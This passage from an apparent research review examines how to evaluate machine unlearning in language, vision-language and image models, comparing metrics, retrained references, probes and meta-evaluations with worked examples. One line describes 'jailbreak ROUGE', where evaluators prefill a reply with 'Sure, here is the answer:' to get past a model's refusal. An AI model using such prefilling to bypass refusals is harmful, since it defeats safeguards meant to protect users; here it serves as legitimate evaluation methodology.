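If the values are consistent across seeds and questions, both rankings describe the models correctly. A researcher who tested only the higher rate and concluded that B is the better method would be mistaking an effect of the chosen rate for a property of the methods, and in that sense the ranking is an artefact.

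But A's sensitivity to update strength is real, and it may matter more than A's slightly better result at the lower rate. A developer who can't train a reference model won't know exactly when to stop, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that settings tuned on one model or dataset frequently fail to transfer to others. B is probably the safer choice for such a developer.

A ranking can also reverse because the methods need different learning rates. If A needs a third of B's learning rate to produce the same changes, their ranking would reverse as a shared rate increases, even though both can achieve the same results. To check for this, a researcher can compare them at equal retain accuracy. If A's forget accuracy is closer to the reference's at every level of retain accuracy, A offers the better trade-off, and it ranked below B at the higher rate because its updates were too strong. If the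 order still changes from one level to another, neither method is better overall, and the choice depends on how much retain accuracy the developer is willing to lose.

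## When does disagreement reveal incomplete forgetting?

An unlearned model may have low forget accuracy while a second test still finds information about the forget set. Incomplete forgetting is a serious explanation for this disagreement if the original model had learned the material, the scorer works, and the unlearned model hasn't collapsed. The second test still needs a control, normally the same test on a model that never trained on the forget set. Without such a model, researchers have to rely on the original model and on questions about retained material, which rule out fewer alternative explanations.

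### Pictures and names

Some of GEMMU's questions about real concepts show a picture, while others give only the name. Chew and colleagues found that after RMU, LLaVA correctly answered 4.5% of the multiple-choice questions about forgotten concepts when the questions showed a picture, but 74.1% when they gave the name. For the Qwen model, the figures were 2.5% and 83.9%.

Two controls suggest that this gap is real. Before unlearning, LLaVA scored 74.9% with pictures and 79.9% with names, so the picture questions were only slightly harder. After unlearning, it still scored 65.7% on picture questions about retained concepts, so it hadn't lost the ability to use pictures in general.

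The retain set also helps distinguish selective forgetting from damage to the model. The changes in LLaVA's scores are relative to its scores before unlearning and combine the three question types. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with a frozen copy of the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set.

| Method | Forget set, picture | Forget set, name | Retain set, picture | Retain set, name |
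|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | −95% | −13% | −6% | −12% |
| SCRUB | −77% | −15% | +26% | +16% |
| Gradient difference | −93% | −100% | +9% | +11% |
| Gradient ascent | −34% | −44% | −31% | −39% |

After RMU, scores on questions that named the concept fell by almost the same proportion for forgotten and retained concepts, so there is no sign that RMU selectively removed the facts. It seems to have broken the link between a concept's appearance and what the model knows about it, which Chew and colleagues call removing an association.

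They classify gradient ascent as removing the whole concept, because both of its forget-set scores fell. But its retain-set scores fell nearly as much, so "general damage" is a better description.

No model has been retrained without this pretraining knowledge for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the questions a model could answer without it. Some are easy to guess, such as the one asking which country Berlin Cathedral is in. But after RMU, LLaVA also scored 64.1% on fill-in-the-blank questions that gave the name, down from 70.9%, and those questions offer no answer options. The best explanation is that LLaVA retained the knowledge. This could still be a good result for a deployer who only wants the model to stop identifying people in photographs.

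### New pictures and reworded questions

If a model fails to recognise a person in the photographs used for unlearning but still recognises them in a new one, it hasn't forgotten the person. GEMMU tests this with five training pictures and ten new pictures of each concept, and also rewords the questions.

In the examples that Chew and colleagues plot, unlearned models did worse on the forget set's training pictures than on new pictures from that set, and better on the retain set's training pictures than on new ones. Both forgetting and retention were therefore strongest on the examples used in the update. The gap was much larger for questions with pictures than for text-only questions under the same settings, perhaps because photographs of one landmark vary more than rewordings of one question.

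The new pictures may simply be easier, so the accuracy gap before unlearning serves as the control. In a hypothetical case, accuracy falls from 80% to 20% on the training pictures and from 76% to 50% on the new ones. The new pictures were 4 points harder before unlearning and are 30 points easier afterwards, so the update changed the gap by 34 points.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, report a similar failure in text-only models. Their benchmark, UGBench, applies 13 unlearning methods and then varies the questions. If the model should forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, the benchmark can:

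- reword the question;
- call Charles by another name, "Charles Philip Arthur George";
- reverse the question and ask who William's father is;
- ask for something that depends on the fact, such as the birthday of Charles's son.

They found that existing methods typically remove only the exact wording and that the models can still recall paraphrased answers.

These variations aren't equally good evidence of incomplete forgetting. A model that can still answer a reworded question has failed to suppress the fact. The reversed question gives more ambiguous evidence, because the retain set may contain other text about William's father, in which case a model retrained without the forget set might answer it too. Wang and colleagues define successful unlearning as matching such a retrained model, but they treat lower forget-set scores for text overlap, answer probability and F1 as better, which is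 closer to testing for non-disclosure.

*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) compares metric scores on the forget set with scores on a related surrogate set. The same caution applies to this comparison, because a model that never saw the forget set may know much of the related material from elsewhere.

### Recovery after option-shuffled training

In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, much of what LLaVA learned depended on the order of the answer options. To make it learn more of the content, they trained a new original model and a new reference on four rotations of each question's options. They used a quarter as many epochs, so the models still saw each question about eight times, and reserved the reversed order for testing.

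This worked fairly well, since the memorisation gap in the reversed order was nearly as large as in the original order (0.15 on MMBench and 0.16 on ScienceQA). They then made 36 unlearned models by running six methods at three learning rates on each dataset, with one seed.

For each model, they took the forget questions that it got wrong in the original order and counted how many it got right in every reordered version:

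| LLaVA's training | Dataset | Unlearned models | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option order | MMBench | 13% | 26% |
| One option order | ScienceQA | 23% | 17% |
| Shuffled orders | MMBench | 9% | 7% |
| Shuffled orders | ScienceQA | 25% | 6% |

Results from the standard pipeline do not clearly exceed the reference. BakLLaVA's were also mixed, with 16% against 10% on MMBench and 26% for both on ScienceQA. After shuffled training, the unlearned models recovered far more ScienceQA answers than the reference did. At the two higher learning rates, every method exceeded the reference, with recovery rates between 7% and 38%. Khan and colleagues conclude that unlearning can suppress an answer in its original format without removing it.

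The comparison with a reference makes this much better evidence than a recovery rate alone, but the reference's rate is imprecise. The ScienceQA reference got only 18 forget questions wrong, so its 6% recovery rate means it recovered one of them. If its true recovery rate were 25%, it would still recover at most one about 4% of the time.

The unlearned models' recovery rate on ScienceQA also hardly differs between the two kinds of training, at 23% and 25%. Most of the contrast comes from the reference, which recovered four of 23 missed questions after standard training and one of 18 after shuffled training. A reasonable explanation is that training on several orders should make a model's answers more consistent, so the reference would recover fewer by luck. The unlearned models should have become more consistent too, so their rate would have fallen if they had recovered answers only by luck.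 However, this argument depends on a difference of three questions in the reference's results.

There is a further problem in that the two percentages cover different questions. The reference fails only on questions that it couldn't answer without the forget set, while an unlearned model also fails on some that the reference gets right. Imagine an unlearned model that misses 48 questions, including the 18 that the reference misses, and recovers 12 of the 48:

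| Source of the 12 recovered answers | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| All from the 30 questions that the reference gets right | The update blocked answers that the model could have known without the forget set |
| Eight from the 18 that the reference misses | The model probably kept some forget-set information |

Both cases give a recovery rate of 25%. The published rates are therefore good evidence of suppression on ScienceQA but weaker evidence of incomplete forgetting. Comparing recovery only on the questions the reference misses would be more informative.

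The unlearned models recovered 25% of the questions on ScienceQA and 9% on MMBench, but this difference does not mean that either dataset is faulty. The models had memorised about the same amount on both, so a failure to learn is an unlikely explanation, and the reference recovered just one question on each. All the models for a dataset came from one original model, so the difference could be a quirk of that model. The MMBench result doesn't show complete removal, because moving the answer options is a mild test and the facts might return under a stronger one.

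### Closer in score, farther in activations

To see whether unlearning brought a model nearer to the reference, Khan and colleagues used the original model as a baseline that represents doing nothing. They counted how many of the 170 healthy models from the main experiment ended up closer to the reference than the original model was:

| Measure | Closer than the original model | Farther or no closer |
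|---|---|---|
| Operating-point distance, D | 132 | 38 |
| Activation distance | 11 | 159 |
| Output divergence | 65 | 105 |

Measured by activations, the median model ended 13% to 31% farther away, depending on the setting, and the 11 exceptions got closer by at most 2.2%. Measured by output divergence, 49 of 85 models got closer on ScienceQA, but only 16 of 85 did on MMBench. The activation result held under shuffled training, where only one of 26 healthy models got closer.

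This comparison is more useful than a raw activation distance because it accounts for how far each model started from the reference. It shows that a model can match the reference's accuracy without matching its activations. Khan and colleagues also claim that the updates fail to find the direction that separates the original model from the reference, but distance alone can't establish that.

In this invented example, a model's activations have two coordinates. The first holds everything that the forget set changed, and the second holds something unrelated. The reference is at (3, 0):

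| Model | Activations | Distance from the reference | Effect of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | 3.0 | All still there |
| A | (0, 2) | 3.6 | All still there |
| B | (3, 4) | 4.0 | All gone |

Both unlearned models are farther from the reference than the original was. B has lost every effect of the forget set but picked up a large unrelated change, so it is the farthest of the three. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to measure how far each model moved along the line from the original to the reference.

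Moving 0.53 to 0.85 times the starting distance at right angles to that line would be enough to produce the observed increases of 13% to 31%.

Another result suggests that the updates did cause unrelated changes. Khan and colleagues measured how often each unlearned model gave the same answer as the reference on test questions that neither had trained on. Models with lower forget accuracy agreed with the reference less often (rho = 0.91 to 0.95), and the correlation stayed positive among healthy models (0.68 to 0.89). Leftover knowledge of the forget questions wouldn't naturally explain disagreement on other questions, so some of the activation distance probably reflects wider changes to the model.

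### Features of image classifiers

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) made a similar comparison on a much larger forgetting task. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then unlearned 100 randomly chosen classes. They compared the models' *features*, the activations that the last layer uses to choose a class.

Their measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), tests whether two models treat the same images as similar to one another. It ranges from 0 to 100 when expressed as a percentage, and reordering the neurons doesn't change it. They computed it on three other image collections. The last column below averages the three:

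| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA with the retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 86.9 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 86.3 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 9.4 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forget image its most likely label from the remaining classes. DUCK moves each forget image's features towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. Models unlearned with either method almost match the reference's accuracies, but their features are still more like the original model's than the reference's. The same was true of every unlearning method that Kim and colleagues tested.

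That comparison disadvantages any method that makes small changes, because unlearning starts from the original model. A model moving in a straight line towards the reference would have to go more than halfway to end up closer to the reference than to the original. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK end slightly closer to the reference than the original was, unlike most of the models in the Khan study.

Kim and colleagues then repeated unlearning but updated only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged. For many methods, this gave similar accuracies to updating the whole network, and the two versions had very similar features. The researchers infer that the methods take a shortcut by changing how the last layer uses the features.

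When the classes to forget are chosen at random, even a perfect unlearning method has little to change. In one comparison on ImageNet, CKA between the original and reference models was about 88%, probably because similar classes remained in the retain set. For example, a model that never trains on one breed of dog can still learn much the same features from other breeds.

Kim and colleagues therefore chose forget classes that resembled the classes in one of their test collections, which left fewer substitutes in the retain set. The original and reference models became less alike, particularly as the number of forgotten classes rose from 100 to 300. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK still matched the reference's accuracies well, but they matched its features less and less. This is stronger evidence that the methods leave features in place, because the experiment widened the difference they were supposed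 to reproduce. A second reference trained with a different seed would show how much of the remaining difference is variation between training runs.

CKA doesn't identify what the remaining features contain, so a low value isn't by itself a sign of retained knowledge. In the table, gradient ascent produced the features least like the reference's, but it also destroyed the model's accuracy on the retain set.

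### Linear probes

A *linear probe* tests more directly for information about the forget set. The experimenter freezes an unlearned model's features, trains a new linear classifier on them and measures its accuracy. The training data includes labelled forget-set images, so the probe could learn the forgotten classes from scratch if the features are good enough.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran this test on ResNet classifiers and included a retrained reference. These are the probe's accuracies on test images from the forgotten classes:

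| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained reference | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |

NegGrad+ is a version of gradient difference. Before the probe, the three unlearned models in each column had forget accuracies between 0% and 5.5%, so the probe and forget accuracy disagree sharply.

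For one CIFAR-100 class, this disagreement is not evidence of incomplete forgetting. The probe scored 85.2% on the reference model, which had never seen the class, and lower on every unlearned model. Features learned by distinguishing the other 99 classes probably help with the hundredth. Gao and colleagues also attribute the reference model's high scores largely to transferable features.

On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, the probe recovered 30.4% from the reference but 54.7% to 61.1% from the five methods that had reduced ordinary forget accuracy below 10%. General features explain about as much as the reference's score, so the excess of 24 to 31 points suggests that the unlearned models kept something from training on those 20 classes. Without a reference, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that unlearning had failed on the other dataset too.

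Gao and colleagues also explain how forget accuracy can reach zero while the features stay the same. In a thoroughly trained classifier, the features of each class gather around an average vector μ, and the last layer has a weight vector w that points the same way. The classifier favours the class whose weight vector best matches an image's features. Under simplifying assumptions that include fixed features, they prove that gradient ascent on class k gives

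w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1

so the forgotten class's weight vector now points directly away from its own images. Every other class matches them better, and the model never chooses class k. The images still form a neat cluster, which a new classifier can easily find.

To remove information from the features as well, Gao and colleagues force each weight vector to equal its class's average features during unlearning. They treat lower probe accuracy as better, even below the reference's value. With this constraint, the noise-based method UNSIR scored 31.2% for one CIFAR-10 class, while the reference scored 77.4%. Such a low score may suit a developer who wants the class to be hard to relearn, but it isn't close to what retraining would produce. They also say that their versions consistently score below the reference, but on Tiny-ImageNet with 20 classes, four of the five scored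 above it.

### RULER's two measures

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) looked for traces of individual records instead of whole classes. They trained small networks on ten tabular datasets, such as medical and banking records, and unlearned a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each. Four unlearning methods passed the usual output tests on average. Cosma and Finke then applied two measures to the networks' features.

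The first, M₂, needs a retrained reference. It takes the cosine similarity between a record's features in the unlearned model and in the reference, then compares forget-set records with retain-set records:

M₂ = mean similarity over the forget set − median similarity over the retain set

Both networks start from the same random weights, because features from different starting points wouldn't be directly comparable. A negative M₂ means forget records match the reference less well than retain records do. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget fraction, and significantly so in ten, but the gaps were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047.

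Subtracting a median from a mean is a problem because the result can be nonzero even when the two sets are identical. Suppose nine records in ten have a similarity of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.90, in both sets. The mean is 0.981 and the median is 0.99, so M₂ is −0.009, which is larger in magnitude than any gap in the experiment.

Cosma and Finke chose the median because a few retain records match the reference poorly, and they acknowledge how much this choice matters. In a simpler significance test, replacing the median with the mean reduced the significant results from 12 of 12 to three and reversed the sign of five. They also report that pairs of independently retrained references can produce a value of zero. That control helps, but the few poorly matched records may be more extreme when one model has gone through unlearning. M₂ is therefore only modest evidence of a residue.

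The second measure, M₄, does not use a reference. For each forget record, it finds the most similar retain record and ranks that similarity among the corresponding values for the retain records. If forget records are no different from retain records on this measure, the average rank should be 0.50. Cosma and Finke interpret a higher average as a sign of memorisation.

On the Breast Cancer dataset, M₄ was about 0.60 after unlearning, but the retrained reference gave similar values, as it did within the other datasets. The reference had never trained on the forget records, so the high value must come from where those records naturally lie among the others. Cosma and Finke therefore attribute the deviations to the geometry of the features.

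They still use M₄ to diagnose memorisation in other settings. In a network trained to classify gender from photographs of faces, M₄ was 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, which they interpret as a sign that the network had memorised identities. The forget set contained every photograph of the chosen people, so a high value means these photographs lay unusually close to those of other people. Ordinary resemblance could also cause this. The right comparison is again a network that never trained on the chosen people, and 0.50 may be the wrong target.

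### Does an internal difference mean retained knowledge?

Two networks can have different activations and behave identically. For example, if a layer has two neurons with values of 3 and 1, swapping them along with all their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes its activation vector from (3, 1) to (1, 3), a distance of about 2.8. Training from another seed can produce similar but less exact rearrangements. On this view, a distance from the reference may reflect an arbitrary difference or damage, and it is a mistake to call it retained knowledge.

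One reply is that the strictest goal of unlearning is to match retrained models. Unlearned models that differ systematically from retrained ones fail that goal even if nobody can extract a single fact from them. This reply is valid, but showing such a difference requires several retrained references, because it has to be larger than the differences among the references themselves.

A better reply is to test specifically for forget-set information. The linear probe on Tiny-ImageNet does this, because general damage would more likely lower the probe's accuracy than raise it above the reference's. Swapping neurons would not affect the probe, since its weights are fitted to the neurons in their new order.

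Even then, the probe shows only that a new classifier can use the information, and the unlearned model may never use it. A relearning test can show whether a little training brings the answers back. Activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another, can show whether those activations affect the output.

The practical risk from unused information depends on who can access it. Cosma and Finke say that the small residues they found pose no demonstrated risk when outsiders see only a classifier's outputs. Some services give users the feature vectors for search or for training other models, and an outsider could run the probe on those vectors.

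## Which metrics hold up on models whose training history is known?

When two metrics disagree about an unlearned model, researchers usually have no independent record of how much the model has forgotten. They can instead train some models with certain facts and others without, then check whether a metric's scores separate the two groups. This is called a *meta-evaluation*, since it tests the metrics rather than the unlearning methods.

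### Models with and without the facts

Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B for their meta-evaluation. They tested whether metrics could detect knowledge of the answers to 400 TOFU questions about 20 invented authors.

Thirty copies, the *positive pool*, trained on these facts, written as the original answers, paraphrased answers or biographies. The other 30, the *negative pool*, trained on facts about the remaining 180 authors. Some of these also trained on a decoy, either the 400 questions with wrong answers or a set of celebrity biographies. Five learning rates and two training lengths gave ten models for each version of the data.

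The decoy models, trained on wrong answers, make it harder for a metric to pass the test by accident. Their training included the questions and they write in the right style, so a metric that responds only to style will not distinguish them from models that have learned the facts.

*Faithfulness* is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random model from the positive pool scores higher than a random model from the negative pool. Suppose that a metric gives these scores to eight models:

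| Pool | Scores |
|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Negative | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

Pairing each of the four positive models with each of the four negative ones gives 16 pairs. The positive model scores higher in 14 of them, so faithfulness is 14 ÷ 16, or about 0.88. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Dorna and colleagues also find the threshold that classifies the most models correctly. In this example, a threshold of 0.55 correctly classifies seven of the eight.

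With 30 independent models in each pool, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04. The real pools contain less information because many of their models share the same training data. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two metrics is therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful.

### Robustness to relearning and quantisation

The second part of the test uses about 400 unlearned models from eight methods. Dorna and colleagues trained each one for a further epoch on the forget set, and gave the retrained reference the same training. The comparison with the reference helps with the objection that a relearning test may teach the facts it is meant to reveal. If higher scores mean more knowledge, the robustness of a metric to relearning is

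R = min(rise in the reference's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score, 1)

If relearning raises the reference model's score from 0.10 to 0.40 and the unlearned model's from 0.15 to 0.65, R is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. The unlearned model recovered faster than a model learning the facts for the first time, so its low score before relearning was misleading.

*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with less precision, here four bits each. It adds no information about the forget set, but it can undo a small update. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantisation rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5. Robustness to quantisation is

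Q = min(score before ÷ score after, 1)

Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general performance, as well as models that the metric didn't classify as unlearned. They then combined the results with harmonic means, where HM(x, y) = 2xy ÷ (x + y):

robustness = HM(R, Q)

overall score = HM(faithfulness, robustness)

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. A metric that always gave the same value would be perfectly stable under quantisation, but its faithfulness would be only 0.5.

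| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
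| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

*Extraction strength* measures how much of an answer the model can finish by itself. If the model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer before it writes the rest exactly, it scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. *Exact memorisation* is the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true tokens before each one. For *jailbreak ROUGE*, the evaluator starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" to get past a refusal.

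The four membership attacks all start from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. LOSS uses the average error, ZLib divides that error by the compressed length of the text, and Min-K uses only the least likely tokens. Min-K++ does the same as Min-K after adjusting each token's score for how predictable the text is at that point.

The truth ratio is the most faithful metric but one of the least robust to relearning. It may still measure the model's current preferences correctly, because if an update only suppressed the facts, an accurate measure of the model's outputs should rise quickly when relearning brings them back. But a low R means that a good score before relearning is poor evidence that the facts were removed.

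The robustness scores also come from different groups of models, because each metric is scored only on the models it classifies as unlearned. A metric with a strict threshold might score well because only thoroughly altered models pass it.

### An earlier design based on correlation

Qizhou Wang and colleagues had already compared four metrics (answer probability, ROUGE, exact memorisation and extraction strength) in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2025). According to Dorna and colleagues, Wang's team measured the linear correlation between each metric's scores before and after attacks such as jailbreaking and relearning. Extraction strength performed best there too.

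Dorna and colleagues object that this design doesn't check whether a metric detects knowledge. An irrelevant measurement, such as the average length of a model's replies, could have a correlation near 1 under every attack. They also argue that a linear relationship is the wrong standard, and that researchers should compare the change with the change in a retrained model.

Suppose relearning raises three unlearned models' scores from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, while the reference's score rises by only 0.1. The correlation is 1, but R is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 for each model. The metric could safely be used to rank the three models, since their order stays the same, but not to certify that any of them had lost the facts. For a researcher who only wants to compare methods, Wang and colleagues' criterion is therefore more suitable than the objection suggests, provided that somebody has checked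 faithfulness separately.

### Testing activations by patching them into another model

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the meta-evaluation with 20 metrics, including their own *Unlearning Depth Score* (UDS). They again used 30 models in each pool, plus 150 unlearned models from eight methods.

UDS tests whether the original model can still use the unlearned model's activations to produce the forgotten fact:

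1. Give the original model a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the words that contain the fact, such as the name of a birthplace.
2. At one layer, replace the original model's activations at the positions that predict those words with the retrained reference's. The log-probability falls by Δ₁, which shows how much the layer contributes that the reference lacks.
3. Repeat the replacement with the unlearned model's activations to get a second fall, Δ₂.
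4. Do the same at every layer, and keep the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.

The score for one question is

UDS = Σ Δ₁ × clip(Δ₂ ÷ Δ₁) ÷ Σ Δ₁

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. Suppose that two layers have Δ₁ values of 0.4 and 1.6, and Δ₂ values of 0.1 and 1.2. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.75, and UDS is (0.4 × 0.25 + 1.6 × 0.75) ÷ 2.0 = 0.65. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful as the reference's.

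As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set. UDS was 0.15 and 0.50 respectively, so it is roughly proportional to the share of data left out. A model trained without any of the forget set scored 1.00, but this was guaranteed because Δ₁ came from the same model.

UDS ranked first with an overall score of 0.951 (faithfulness 0.971, robustness 0.932). The *logit lens*, which applies the original model's final decoding step to the activations at each layer, came second at 0.902, and extraction strength came third at 0.875.

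UDS's designers also chose the robustness formulas on which it scored highest, so an independent test would be useful. UDS also uses the model's internals and a retrained reference, which most of the other metrics lack. But that access isn't enough to ensure a high score, because centred kernel alignment (CKA) had it too and came last. CKA's faithfulness was 0.648, and its robustness to relearning was 0.013.

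CKA's result is a reason to be cautious about activation distance, which also compares a model's internal state with the reference's. Lee and colleagues explain that an update can change the geometry of the activations without removing any knowledge. None of these meta-evaluations tested activation distance, so its faithfulness is unknown.

### Why the rankings of metrics differ

Lee and colleagues changed the robustness formulas because the originals penalise only a rise in apparent knowledge. Quantisation can also make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whether or not the facts are still there. They therefore penalise changes in both directions:

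Q = 1 − |after − before| ÷ (after + before)

R = 1 − |rise in unlearned model − rise in reference| ÷ (|rise in unlearned model| + |rise in reference|)

If quantisation halves a score from 0.2 to 0.1, the original Q is 1 and the new one is 0.67.

Across the 12 metrics that both studies tested, the two faithfulness rankings are almost the same (Spearman's rho = 0.97). The robustness rankings agree much less (rho = 0.47). On relearning, ROUGE's score fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and the truth ratio's fell from 0.43 to 0.23.

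Lee and colleagues attribute ROUGE's low score to unlearned models that recover much faster than the reference. The new formula alone can't explain these falls in that way, because it always gives such models a higher R than the original formula did. Their new R is 2r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the original R, so the 0.60 in the earlier example becomes 0.75. If fast recovery is the cause, Lee and colleagues' models must have recovered much faster than those in the first study.

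The choice of models may also explain why LOSS rose from 0.48 to 0.94 on quantisation, when the new formula would raise a typical 0.48 to only about 0.65. Dorna and colleagues quantised only models trained at the lowest learning rate, where rounding is most likely to undo the update. Lee and colleagues' 150 models include higher rates, so many of their updates may have been too large for rounding to reverse.

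Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ran a third meta-evaluation on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 13 metrics and MLLMU-Bench. BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words, came first with 0.950. Here is where some of the metrics came in each study:

| Metric | Dorna and colleagues, of 12 | Lee and colleagues, of 20 | Chen and colleagues, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
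| Extraction strength | 1 | 3 | Not tested |
| Truth ratio | 3 (tie) | 16 | 3 |
| Answer probability | 5 (tie) | 5 (tie) | 5 |
| ROUGE | 8 | 17 | 2 |
| Min-K++ | 12 | 15 | 13 |

The most consistent results are that extraction strength ranks high in both studies that tested it and that Min-K++ ranks low. ROUGE ranks near the bottom in one study and near the top in another.

The quantisation scores in the third study aren't comparable with those in the first. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of ratio as Dorna and colleagues, but apply it to scores where higher means more forgetting. Suppose quantisation raises apparent knowledge from 0.1 to 0.2. Dorna and colleagues' formula gives 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.50. If the forgetting score is one minus the knowledge score, Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89. This may partly explain why ten of their 13 metrics scored above 0.92 on quantisation.

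Both studies use the same formula for faithfulness, but their faithfulness rankings also differ. Across the seven shared metrics, rho is −0.32. This doesn't establish a conflict, because with only seven metrics, chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about half the time. But a metric's faithfulness on TOFU can't yet be used to predict its faithfulness on picture questions.

### Had the vision-language models learned the facts?

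MLLMU-Bench narrowly failed the memorisation check in the rebuilt study by Khan and colleagues, so the models in Chen and colleagues' positive pool may not have known many of the facts that they were supposed to contain. The pools used six versions of the data and five learning rates, with correct facts in three versions and none in the others. Chen and colleagues don't report forget accuracy for the pools, but they do for two other models, one trained on everything and one on the retain set only:

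| Measure on the forget set | Trained on everything | Trained on retain set only |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Classification accuracy | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.242 | 0.207 |
| Answer probability | 0.499 | 0.254 |

The first gap would amount to one question on a 96-question test. Both accuracy gaps are far below the 15 points that Khan and colleagues required. The model that had never seen the forget set did better on both tasks in a held-out test about the same people.

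Answer probability shows a large gap, though, so training had an effect. The model seems to have learned the wording of the answers but not how to use the facts in another format. If the pools are similar, this would explain much of the metric ranking. Fill-in-the-blank and classification accuracy had faithfulness of only 0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.92 for answer probability and 0.91 for BLEU. The two accuracy metrics may have failed to separate the pools because the pools hardly differed in what those metrics measure.

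So the study gives reasonable evidence that BLEU detects exposure to the training text. It gives weaker evidence that BLEU detects knowledge of the facts, or that accuracy is a bad metric on a dataset the model has learned. Reporting the forget accuracy of each model in the pools would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Does faithfulness carry over to unlearned models?

The pools contain only models that never went through unlearning. A metric might separate the pools well and still give the wrong result for an unlearned model, because an unlearning update can change a model in ways that ordinary training doesn't.

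Lee and colleagues give an example. The logit lens has a faithfulness of 0.927, which makes it one of the best metrics on the pools. They applied it to a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know", on a question where the forgotten answer was "historical fiction". The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, but UDS gave 0.209:

| Layer | Erasure by logit lens | Erasure by UDS |
|---|---|---|
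| 9 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Their explanation is that the update had rotated or distorted the activations in the middle layers. The logit lens applies the same fixed decoder to every layer, and that decoder no longer fits the altered activations. In UDS, the original model's later layers can still process them and recover the answer. Models in the pools never had such an update, so the logit lens's weakness doesn't show there.

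This is a single example, and it assumes that UDS is right. There is good reason to believe a low UDS, because random damage to the activations would make the answer less likely and so raise the score. For the same reason, a high UDS is ambiguous, since a collapsed model could score 1 without having lost the facts selectively. The score is also capped at 1, so it can't distinguish a model that matches the reference from one that goes far beyond it. Lee and colleagues recommend checking general performance alongside the score.

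If faithfulness on the pools carried over, the most faithful metrics should tend to be the most robust when unlearned models relearn the facts. The correlation (rho) between faithfulness and relearning robustness is −0.16 across all 12 of Dorna and colleagues' metrics and 0.24 across all 20 of Lee and colleagues', and neither value is clearly different from zero.

Relearning robustness is only an indirect measure of a metric's accuracy on unlearned models. Still, these weak correlations suggest that faithfulness on the pools is a minimum requirement. A metric that fails on the pools is unlikely to do better on harder cases, but one that passes still needs testing on unlearned models.

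Two metrics that both do fairly well on the pools can also disagree sharply about an unlearned model. UNDIAL trains a model to copy its own earlier predictions with the correct tokens made less likely. Lee and colleagues' chosen UNDIAL model had a UDS of 0.871, above the 0.77 that best separated the pools, so by that threshold it had lost the facts. But its combined score for similarity to the reference under four membership attacks was only 0.091 out of 1. The scores alone can't show whether the model still had a detectable trace of its training or its probabilities on the forget set had become abnormal in the other direction.

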